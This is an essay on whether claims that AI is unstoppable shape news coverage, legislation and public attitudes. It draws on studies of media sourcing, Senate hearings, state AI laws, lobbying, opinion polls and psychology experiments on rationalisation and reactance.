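The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

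None of these agreements limits what either country may build. Both countries also give up little under the military understanding, since few generals want a machine to run a war. Neither government has published a way to check that the other is complying. The incident channel may be more useful, because a government that can ask about a suspicious event is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

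The two governments are still competing. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Such restrictions slow China, which gives American companies more room to be careful, but they may also convince China that the United States wants to win rather than slow down.

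The talks are weak evidence that the two countries could jointly restrain AI, but stronger evidence that China is willing to discuss the subject. Neither government has yet made an offer that would test whether the other would accept real limits.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are only months apart.

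The AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because most of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the estimate does not show that competitors would quickly fill the gap if Anthropic really stopped.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The table shows how far such waits would push back three milestones if they applied throughout the period of rapid progress. The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the rest come from Lifland. Both sources used the AI Futures Project's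 model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock explain that even a long wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his proposed waiting period would provide a few months.

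Critics called the measures inadequate or questioned whether the delay was real. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

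The delay does show that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its competitors. A pause long enough for Anthropic to lose its position would be better evidence about replaceability, provided outsiders could see whether competitors sped up, carried on as before or slowed down. Amodei's theory of a race to the top implies that at least some of them would slow down too.

A longer slowdown would soon require other countries to take part. If the gaps Amodei describes are right, one American company could pause for a few months before a competitor overtook it, and all American companies together could pause for 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers overtook them. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

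## How the claim enters news coverage and legislative debate

Any law or treaty that restrains AI needs legislators who think restraint can work, and many feel unsure of the subject. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that 52% of the American local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Such officials have to rely on news reports and expert witnesses, and AI companies supply a good share of both.

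An executive's claim that nobody can stop AI could affect the law if journalists repeat it, legislators believe it, and that belief changes how they vote. Researchers have carefully counted whom journalists quote, but they know much less about what legislators believe and almost nothing about whether a belief in inevitability changes votes.

### Who gets quoted

The best-known study, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry's new products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* adds that 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Brennen concluded that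 such coverage makes AI look like a private commercial matter and plays down what governments could do. Articles about product launches rarely discuss whether the law should allow the products.

Later studies found a similar share for industry in other countries. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, had coders read 1,588 Swiss, German, British and American newspaper articles from November 2020 to November 2022 and record who offered each interpretation of AI. Journalists offered 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, business people offered about 36%, close to the British figure, and scientists about 31%.

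These shares depend heavily on what researchers count. When Zai and colleagues had software count the people who were grammatical subjects in the same articles, politicians came first with 32.8%. Many of those politicians did something in the story but didn't explain what AI means.

The highest figure for industry comes from Barakat (2024), *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, which found that 67% of the people the New York Times quoted in a sample of AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The Times called industry insiders "experts" and a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat works for a firm that studies the politics of technology, does not report the number of articles, and covers only three months of one newspaper, so 67% is a poor guide to the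 press in general.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined whether quoting a company changes what an article tells readers. They studied 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. About three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company. The table compares articles that did and did not cite people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who had helped develop it.

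| People cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles that cited only people with a stake were also almost four times as likely to predict that AI would improve as articles that cited only people without one. The choice of sources may not have caused this difference, because the subject of a story could explain both its sources and its tone. For example, a reporter covering a new product calls the company that makes it, while one covering a wrongful arrest calls the victim's lawyer.

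Journalists can also disagree with the people they quote. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% in the New York Times still emphasised costs, usually because the journalist added criticism, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

### Inevitability without hype

News coverage can favour AI products without presenting AI as unstoppable. Vicsek and colleagues found little extravagant language, and more complaints that AI had disappointed than promises that it would transform the world. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses. All the articles predate ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 made AI a much bigger story.

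More recent studies of the tone of AI coverage have mixed results. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news about AI draws cautionary lessons more often than news from elsewhere. Much of the difference disappears after controlling for the articles' overall negativity, and North American stories that are not mainly about AI are gloomier too. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 articles as positive and 32% as neutral. All of them covered companies' use of AI, a subject that favours success stories.

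News articles can be gloomy about AI and still treat its arrival as inevitable. João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for this assumption in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring idea that they call "open-ended technological inevitability". The coverage presents AI as certain to affect everyone, while governments, companies, experts and citizens fight over how. Magalhães thinks that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech", and that they arguably should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies develop and release it.

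This is the best evidence that the press passes on something like an inevitability claim, but the press's version is weaker than the one Mechanize's founders make. Readers learn that AI's effects are unavoidable but its course is undecided, which implies that politics matters. Journalists may also have reached the idea without help from companies, since by 2023 they could see hundreds of millions of people using chatbots.

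### Six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead its development to protect American values and interests.

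Her most striking example of the second idea is a shared metaphor. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony. Both men were using one of the most common clichés about technology.

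In another of Leach's examples, Sam Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not do so yet. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. Here the order of events is consistent with Altman having influenced Blumenthal, but Blumenthal could have heard the same hope in many other places, and the example concerns AI's benefits rather than its inevitability.

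Blumenthal is also Leach's main example of a senator influenced by the idea of inevitability. At the second hearing he mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that he went from predicting there would be no pause to dismissing laws that would slow or seriously shape AI, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. If she is right, he treated a forecast of what legislators would do as a limit on what they could do, although he could vote for such laws himself.

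However, the shift appears only in her reading of one remark, and the rest of that remark is an argument for more law. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers to prevent crimes. In September 2023 he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced models. He still supported regulation that could slow companies down, even though he had set aside the idea of a pause.

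Leach's evidence about Altman is weaker still, because she infers his belief from what he didn't say. He contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society can adapt, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that he didn't mention the option of not building it. But he could have left that out because he thought stopping was undesirable, or because nobody had asked. His 2021 description of the future as "unstoppable" is much better evidence of what he believes.

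The description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry is also doubtful. The paper puts industry's share at ten of sixteen participants in one place, but elsewhere it gives the number of witnesses as 21, which matches its appendix. The appendix places only eight of the 21 wholly in the technology industry. Including those with partial or former ties raises the count to 13, or 62%, but that group includes Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the call for a pause, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who came to criticise the company. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so nobody there was likely to discuss whether to stop advanced AI.

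Leach coded the testimony herself and gives examples of each idea instead of counting how often it came up. Her examples show that the claim appeared in the testimony and that at least two senators said similar things. She has no record of what the senators believed beforehand, so she cannot show that the testimony changed anyone's mind.

A precedent that she cites is better documented. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found that technology executives described privacy as a matter of individual choice and control at every one of more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission's reports and guidance often adopted the same idea and incorporated the industry's practices. To make an equally strong case about inevitability, a researcher would need to find the claim in bills, committee reports or officials' stated reasons for rejecting a stricter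 rule.

### National strategies and rival manifestos

Governments have called AI inevitable in their own policy documents. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022) compared documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises their finding that all four countries present AI as inevitable and disruptive, and conclude that the state must lead. The countries differ in the political and economic future they want from AI. Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a lock-in effect, in which governments need returns on the investments they have made and need to keep their promises.

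Officials write national AI strategies to justify spending on AI, so a strategy that called AI avoidable would be surprising. The four strategies are good evidence that governments find the language of inevitability useful, but weak evidence that they learned it from companies, since a ministry that wants a larger budget has its own reason to say that the country cannot opt out.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps outside government, using one text for each. A text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, represents the safety advocates. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. A text from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies how AI harms marginalised communities, represents the critics. Oldenburg and Papyshev find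 determinism in all three. The safety advocates foresee extinction, the accelerationists foresee abundance, and the critics foresee deeper inequality, and each camp treats its future as settled unless people adopt its remedy.

Someone who predicts extinction unless governments build an off switch thinks that a serious effort would change the outcome, which is the opposite of an inevitability claim. The critics insist in their text that people may refuse to build harmful systems. Even Andreessen, who treats regulators as a threat to progress, would have no need to fight them if progress were unstoppable. All three texts tend to offer one way out and dismiss the others, but one text per camp is not enough to show how common that is.

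Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same determinism in the EU's AI Act, because it sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, because it used computing power as a measure of danger. Both choices may be crude, but a government that sets a threshold for oversight is acting as if it has some control. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and name lobbying and the media as possible routes.

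Lawmakers hear more than one view. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bakiner's (2023) study of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, in which companies, campaigners and others disagreed about how far law can or should guide technology.

### The same claim, opposite laws

The claim that AI cannot be stopped is an argument against banning it, but people who accept the claim can want very different laws. Being unable to stop something can be a reason to regulate, as when coastal states adopt strict building codes because nobody can stop hurricanes. Dally used the genie metaphor to suggest that controls on AI would be futile, whereas Blumenthal used the gold rush metaphor to call for law enforcers. Amodei thinks that stopping AI is infeasible but wants the law to slow it down.

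Some invented numbers show why the claim leaves room for both views. Suppose that AI will do 100 units of harm without any law, and that safety rules would reduce this to 60. A ban would prevent all the harm if it worked and none if it failed. If *s* is the chance that it works, the two policies prevent, on average,

ban: 100*s*  rules: 40.

A legislator who thinks a ban has a 50% chance of working should prefer the ban. If the legislator becomes convinced that nobody can stop AI, *s* falls to zero, but the rules still prevent 40 units of harm, so the claim turns a supporter of a ban into a supporter of rules. A lobbyist who also opposes the rules needs another argument, such as that they would not work or would cost too much.

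Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation," which would cover particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Other industry witnesses warned that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead. Leach sees a contradiction between calling AI inevitable and calling it so fragile that regulation could stall it. Both claims can be true if AI is certain to arrive somewhere but not certain to arrive first in the United States. The argument against strict rules then depends on competition with other countries rather than on inevitability.

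Dally's reasons also do not fully support his conclusion. Unlike software, the advanced chips that Nvidia sells cannot be sent across a border electronically, so a legislator could accept everything he said about algorithms and still decide to control the chips.

Companies and politicians also argue for waiting until there is more evidence, which is a separate argument from inevitability. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that governments often need regulation to get the evidence, because companies choose what to disclose. They compare recent statements about AI with those of a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably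 positive evidence.

According to this argument it is too early to regulate, while according to Dally's it is too late. A legislator cannot easily accept both, but either can lead to a weaker law, so one cannot tell from a weak law which argument persuaded the legislators who wrote it.

### Laws that passed anyway

Local officials' support for regulating AI grew between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that talk of inevitability did not make legislators give up on regulation. Hatz and colleagues found that the share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and AI received heavy news coverage. The surveys cannot show what caused the rise, or whether support would have risen further if officials had heard less about AI being unstoppable.

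Several states have since passed laws regulating AI developers. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

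All three laws require companies to document, report or check what they do, and none forbids building a more capable model. We would expect this from legislators who had concluded that AI is coming and that they should manage it. But a state legislature has another good reason not to attempt a halt, since a developer could move its work to another state within weeks.

Congress has at least considered halting advanced AI development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The bill has not become law, but most bills don't, so this is weak evidence about whether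 members of Congress think a ban is impossible.

In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His request assumes that governments can still shape AI together. Like the state laws, it concerns how to manage AI rather than whether to have it.

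### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies also spend money on politics, which could weaken a law even if no legislator believed AI was inevitable. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

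The specialist AI developers are catching up with larger companies in lobbying spending. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending at $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's at $1.2 million and Nvidia's at $1.25 million. Anthropic had spent $920,000 a year earlier. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, though on many subjects besides AI, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic's $1.97 million is about 0.01% of its revenue in the following quarter.

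Campaign funds are much larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund to support candidates who favour light regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

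The leaders of these companies all expect very powerful AI soon, yet they fund opposing campaigns. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among the issues Anthropic lobbies on. A company's belief that AI is coming evidently does not determine which laws it wants, and the amount it spends on lobbying does not show whether it is asking for more regulation or less.

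Framing and lobbying probably affect different parts of a law. A legislator who believes that nobody can stop AI will not propose a ban, but could still favor a large or small fine. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the final version lowered that maximum to $1 million. Bargaining with the governor and the industry explains that reduction much better than a belief that AI is inevitable does.

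The claim's influence is hard to separate from that of money because the same companies testify, lobby and donate at the same time. Comparing the votes of legislators who heard the same testimony but received different donations would not be enough, since donors prefer candidates who already agree with them. To isolate the claim's effect, researchers could give legislators' staff identical briefings, add the claim that nobody can stop AI to a randomly chosen half, and ask which policies each person would recommend considering. If the claim led staff to drop a ban from their recommendations but keep audits and licences, it would have narrowed the debate independently of money.

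## What hearing that AI is inevitable does to public attitudes

Legislators answer to voters, who also hear that nobody can stop AI. Psychologists have made two opposite predictions about how people react to such news. The first, rationalisation, is that people come to approve of whatever they think is certain, because it is unpleasant to keep wishing for something they cannot have. The second, reactance, is that people who feel they are losing a freedom value it more and resist the loss. Calling AI inevitable could therefore make it more popular through rationalisation or less popular through reactance. People might also go on disliking AI but give up trying to change it.

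### Approving of what seems likely

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested rationalisation in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. They gave 288 people in California a short survey that began with one of five forecasts, supposedly from expert analysts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans rated each man more highly when he seemed more likely to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell and Bush slightly higher as his rose, though the change for Bush narrowly missed statistical significance. People loyal to neither party showed no such pattern.

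A forecast of victory also implies that many other people support the candidate, so the partisans may just have followed the crowd. To avoid this problem, a second experiment used tuition fees. 203 Stanford students were told that their fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of rising or falling, by either a very large or a small amount. Students minded a large rise less when it seemed more likely, and found a large cut less attractive when it seemed less likely. For small changes, likelihood made no difference. Students still much preferred cuts to rises, so rationalisation reduced their dislike of a rise but did not make them favour it.

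If the same pattern holds for AI, inevitability claims should soften opinion mostly among people who expect AI to affect them greatly. But people may not fully believe a prediction they hear. In a separate group of 183 students, raising the stated chance of a tuition change from 20% to 80% raised the students' own rating of its likelihood only from 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale. An AI executive with a financial interest in the claim may be less convincing than a university's trustees.

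### Certain laws and likely laws

In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people accept a restriction when it is certain and resist it when they see a chance of escape. Laurin explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With* that if nothing can be done, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall", but if a person might win, wanting the freedom more motivates them to fight.

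In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (a standardised effect of 0.26), while those told it was likely viewed them less favourably (−0.18, just short of significance). The effects were larger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40), and there was no reliable effect among infrequent drivers.

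In the second experiment, 258 American adults read about a ban on using a phone while driving, in either the United States or India. Reading that an American ban was certain made them value the freedom to use a phone less, while reading that it was likely made them value it more. Bans in India had neither effect, so participants were not simply inferring from the news that a ban was sensible. Resistance was about as strong when the American ban was very likely as when it was only somewhat likely, so even a small chance of avoiding the ban seems to have been enough to provoke it.

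This conflicts with the tuition experiment, in which an 80% chance was enough to soften opinion. One possible reason is that a phone ban takes away a choice, whereas a tuition rise only costs money. People can see AI either way, as a product they may use or as a decision others have made for them. A later paper, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), found that people accepted restrictions when nothing drew their attention to the loss of freedom, or when they were too mentally busy to think about it. An AI feature that arrives in a routine software update may therefore provoke less resistance than an executive's announcement that office work is ending.

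There are reasons to be cautious about all these results. The speed-limit experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference was at least about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for a few sentences of text. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the 2002 or 2012 experiments. Kay and colleagues also acknowledge that William and Claire McGuire looked for rationalisation in 1991 and found none, perhaps because they asked students about dull matters such as the price of sports tickets.

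A classic experiment on a related effect has also failed to replicate. In it, people argue for a position they reject and then supposedly move towards it to reduce the discomfort of contradicting themselves. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat the experiment. The failure doesn't refute the election or tuition results, but it weakens cognitive dissonance theory, which helped to inspire those studies.

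Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people adjust most when a change takes effect. In Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), people viewed a San Francisco ban on plastic water bottles, an Ontario smoking ban and Donald Trump's first presidency more favourably once each had begun. All three were settled beforehand, so certainty alone cannot explain the shift in attitudes. The San Francisco study was tiny, with 29 residents before the ban and 50 after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

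By analogy with the bottle ban, people might come to accept AI by living with it rather than by hearing that it is coming. But *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, found that acceptance fell after the new systems spread. AI keeps changing, whereas a bottle ban stays the same once it takes effect, so people may never feel that AI has settled enough for them to get used to it.

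### Experiments with messages about AI

No published experiment appears to have compared the attitudes of people told that AI is inevitable with those of people told that it could still be stopped. The closest experiments varied the predicted date of AI's arrival, or whether its effects were described as good or bad.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed 2,440 American adults forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060, while a control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed which policies they supported. ScienceBlog reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about losing a job within ten years than the 2026 forecast did, possibly because people found the early date hard to believe.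 Because the experiment varied the date, it tested the effect of hearing that AI is coming soon, not of hearing that nobody can stop it.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, tested wording closer to a claim of inevitability. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Like the genie that senators and witnesses mentioned in 2023, Pandora's box suggests something that nobody can put back, but it also suggests disaster. Either idea could explain the lower support.

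Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, give a better idea of how far a short message can move opinion. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, that AI harms the environment, or nothing at all. The table shows the change compared with the people who read nothing, in points on the survey's scales, which run from −100 to 100 for the first two rows.

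| Opinion | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 | −9.3 |

According to the paper's summary, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.069). The rise after negative messages was significant. Both changes were much smaller than the changes in people's beliefs about the environment, so a message can change how someone sees AI without greatly changing their view of regulation. The messages also differed in subject as well as tone, since the positive one focused on energy-efficient buildings and the negative one discussed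 AI in general.

Brodeur and colleagues found that attributing a message to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. The speaker seems to matter more when they are an AI executive. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, presented warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. An inevitability claim from the same people might divide its audience similarly.

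In its toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies communication, advises campaigners to distinguish AI clearly from human intelligence. It says this reduces fatalism and fear and makes it easier to talk about holding people accountable. This is plausible, since people may find it easier to imagine governing a computer process than a rival mind.

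The research behind this advice tested messages about what AI is and how it can reproduce society's biases, not claims that AI is inevitable. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The institute ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT was either unreleased or only a few months old. People who have since used chatbots every day may be harder to persuade that AI merely finds patterns in data.

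A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give everyone the same description of AI's benefits and dangers, then tell a random third that nobody can stop AI, another third that it is very likely but preventable, and the rest nothing more. Each group would need about 1,600 people, many more than in the speed-limit experiment, to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

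### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Fox News poll from January 2026 in which 59% said so. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found 64% in October. At most 8% in the Fox, Pew and AP-NORC polls thought AI was moving too slowly. The differences between the polls are not evidence of a trend, because pollsters word their questions differently and Pew let people answer "not sure", as 16% did.

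In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data compared with four other surveys, 73% of Americans were also somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about extinction without expecting it, but their concern hardly suggests that they approve of AI.

Opinion has become more negative since 2025. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, but it was 40% in 2023, so distrust has returned to roughly its earlier level. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 percentage points from the previous April. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that AI use grew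 over the same period. Some people evidently adopt AI without coming to like it, perhaps because an employer or school expects them to.

These polls count against the prediction that hearing AI is unstoppable makes people fond of it. They are weak evidence for reactance, because Americans have also heard about lost jobs and rising electricity bills, which would make AI less popular even if nobody had called it inevitable. The polls also cannot show whether opinion would have fallen further without claims that AI is inevitable.

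### Opposition and powerlessness

Pollsters seldom ask whether anyone can still change AI's course, though they often ask whether it is moving too fast. The closest questions concern personal control. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and only 13% felt they had a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%. Recent claims by executives cannot be the only cause of this feeling, because it predates ChatGPT. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a British survey in which a large majority felt unable to influence AI's development.

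People can feel personally powerless and still think that governments could act. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That complaint makes little sense from someone who thinks regulation is impossible. Yet in a Pew survey covered by The Next Web (2026), 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. If both polls describe the same public, the two shares add up to 132%, so at least 32% of Americans think the government has done too little and also doubt that it can regulate AI effectively.

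Feeling powerless may also change what people want. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* describes an experiment in which people who read a threatening article about robots felt less in control of their lives than people who read a dismissive one. Those who felt less in control also tended to prefer a stricter social hierarchy. A person who feels helpless about AI might therefore look for a strong leader to deal with it instead of joining a protest.

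Data centres are the clearest case of active opposition. Annenberg found that 49% of Americans oppose new ones in their area, including 31% who strongly oppose them, while 21% support them. This does not show that the public rejects the claim that AI is inevitable, because people who have given up on stopping AI can still hope to block a local data centre. Local officials usually still have to approve a proposed centre, so it closely resembles the likely law in the speed-limit experiment. Opponents may also have reasons unrelated to AI's future. In a poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses.

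Some rough arithmetic shows why the same person might fight a data centre and ignore superintelligence. Let *v* be what preventing something is worth to that person, *e* the amount by which they think their own effort raises the chance of preventing it, and *c* the cost of the effort. Acting is worthwhile if

*e* × *v* > *c*.

For a resident who would pay $1,000 to keep a data centre away and values a free evening at $50, the planning meeting is worth attending if going raises the chance of a refusal by more than five percentage points, which is conceivable in a small town. Someone who believes that nobody can stop superintelligence thinks that acting has no chance of changing the outcome, and won't give up an evening to oppose it however much they fear it. An inevitability claim could therefore discourage people from acting without changing what they tell pollsters. To detect this, researchers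 would have to measure whether people sign petitions, attend meetings or give money, as well as what they think of AI.

The estimate of *e* can also rise. Laurin and colleagues suggested that citizens rationalise a regime that seems permanent, then turn against it once they see similar regimes fall. Residents who block a data centre may likewise persuade other towns that AI companies can lose. If the company builds in the next county instead, those towns may conclude the opposite.

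## How the claim affects what societies prepare for

People who believe that nobody can stop or redirect AI can still prepare for it, but only by adapting. A government that fears mass unemployment, for example, could try to prevent it by keeping AI out of some jobs, or use taxes and rules to favour tools that assist workers. If it believes that neither is possible, it can still retrain the people who lose their jobs.

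### Comparing prevention with adaptation

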